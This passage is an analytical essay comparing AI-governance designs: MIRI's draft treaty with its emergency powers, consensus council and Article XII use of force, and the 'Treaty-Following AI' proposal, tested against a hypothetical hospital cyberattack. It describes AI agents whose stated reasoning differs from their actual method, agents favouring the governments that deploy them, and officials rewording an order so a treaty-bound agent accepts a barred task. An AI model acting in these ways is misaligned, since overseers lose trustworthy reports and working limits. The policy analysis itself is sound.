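The technical body's Director-General may immediately change the computing limits, the chip limit and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it by consensus. This is a better sunset clause than the one on American national emergencies, which the president renews himself. Article III doesn't prevent the Director-General from reissuing the change on the thirty-first day, but either government could veto it.

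The consensus rule protects Washington and Beijing from each other but gives other countries very little protection. Amendments take effect for all members once the Council agrees, and other governments can only make recommendations. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and give up its large chip clusters, and other countries may still use force against it if they suspect it of building superintelligence. Open amendments by the Council would not be mission creep, since the treaty allows them, but a third country would be joining an agreement that two others could rewrite. The companion draft has a fifteen-member council that decides mostly by majority, which would spread control more widely but let a coalition outvote either superpower.

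Article XII, on "Protective Actions", departs furthest from the nuclear model. A member with "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. This includes projects in countries that never signed. Force must be proportionate, must be a last resort except in emergencies, and may not be used to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

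One government could therefore detect a violation, judge it and punish it. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so it could not find against the United States or China without that country's agreement. Breaching the research limits can justify force, so when a technical division redefines restricted research, it also changes what a member may use force against.

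Scher and colleagues answer that governments will act against such a threat whatever a treaty says, and they cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. A treaty that grants the power can also set conditions on it. This is a reasonable argument for the conditions, but a promise not to retaliate also gives the attacker an assurance it wouldn't otherwise have.

The draft also does little to prevent function creep. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Under the companion draft, the agency would have kept information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. Article X states that the information is for verification but, unlike the American law on tax returns, attaches no penalty to other uses by the two governments.

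The agreement has no end date, only a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might want to solve problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the ban. A ban that began as protection against extinction could then continue because of problems that many treaties have failed to settle. Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that the agreement could help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. If they are right, that is a strong reason to have an agreement, but an agreement doesn't require giving two governments unfiltered records.

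### Treaty-following AI

The third proposal puts the restraint inside the AI agent. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that governments design their AI agents to obey instructions except where an action would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that might apply, interpret them and estimate the chance of a breach, and it would refuse if the risk was too high. An enforcer could use such agents as staff, though they are not enforcers themselves. The paper also mentions that a treaty could require governments to use such agents to police private AI agents.

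This design makes it harder for principals to repurpose the agents. If the agents worked as intended, a government would have to change the treaty before it could give them a forbidden task.

Much then depends on who interprets the treaty. In the basic version, each agent interprets it for itself, and its reading binds nobody else. Each agent would follow the Vienna Convention's rules, including the one on subsequent practice. The paper raises the possibility that the agents' own decisions, perhaps hundreds of thousands a year for each agent, could count as evidence of what governments do. It presents this as protection against false legal documents planted online to mislead the agents. But if the early decisions leaned slightly one way, later agents could treat that leaning as settled law. Inspectors in the centrifuge example needed fifteen years of unopposed practice before their reading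 was treated as settled.

The agents may also favour the governments that deploy them. According to the paper, governments are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests where a treaty has several defensible meanings. People cannot rely on an agent's account of its reasoning either. In tests by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, AI models correctly described how to identify customary international law but had not used that method. A government could therefore act on an interpretation that none of its lawyers had seen.

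The paper answers that governments could test the agents until all parties accepted their conclusions, even if nobody fully understood the reasoning. They could also write much longer treaties that settle many unusual cases in advance, since AI agents can consult thousands of pages. A closed list of tasks would then be less likely to go out of date, although negotiators would still have to agree on every page. The most useful safeguard the paper recommends is leaving final authority over the treaty's meaning to independent human experts. The paper also accepts that today's agents are still too unreliable for the whole scheme.

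### A crisis in year five

Suppose an enforcer has worked well for five years. A criminal gang then uses older, permitted AI models on rented chips to shut down hospital computers in thirty countries, and four hundred patients die. The gang isn't training a model, so the limits in MIRI's draft don't apply. It isn't invading anyone or releasing a biological virus, so it is unclear whether the night watchman should act.

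MIRI's technical body might be able to find the gang within hours, because it monitors how large groups of chips are used. But the Director-General's emergency powers don't cover this, so the body should refuse. The Council could try to delegate the task to the body. The delegation would be open and easy to reverse, because either government could later veto it, but the Council probably can't delegate a power the agreement never gave it. The two governments could fix that with an amendment, which they could pass within days without another member's vote.

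Both governments also have an easier option that would leave the enforcer's mandate unchanged. They already receive the technical body's records, so each country's police could ask its own intelligence services to search them. Singapore's police could get contact-tracing data in much the same way. Once the records had helped to save lives, the next request might concern bank fraud.

The night watchman could probably stop the attack itself, if it counted as a catastrophe. A simulated panel of sensible people would presumably say that it did, and few of us would want a different answer. If another gang caused forty deaths the following year, the panel would have to explain why forty deaths are different from four hundred. The post doesn't specify whether earlier rulings would bind later ones. If they did, each rescue could widen the AI's job, and narrowing it again by amendment would require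 the consent of powers whose hospitals the AI had saved. If they didn't, governments could not predict what the AI would do.

Suppose the technical body's staff are treaty-following agents. If they are told to trace the gang, they should refuse because the agreement doesn't allow it. Governments would then have to debate an amendment in public while the hospitals were still offline. A narrow mandate is supposed to work this way, and some patients might die as a result.

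Officials under that pressure would look for a better way to phrase the order. The gang may have adapted its models, which breaks the agreement if it used enough computing power. An order to check the gang for prohibited training would therefore fall within the mandate, and would produce the same names and addresses. An agent inclined to favour its own government might well accept it. If it still refused, the government could give the records to an ordinary AI agent that follows no treaty.
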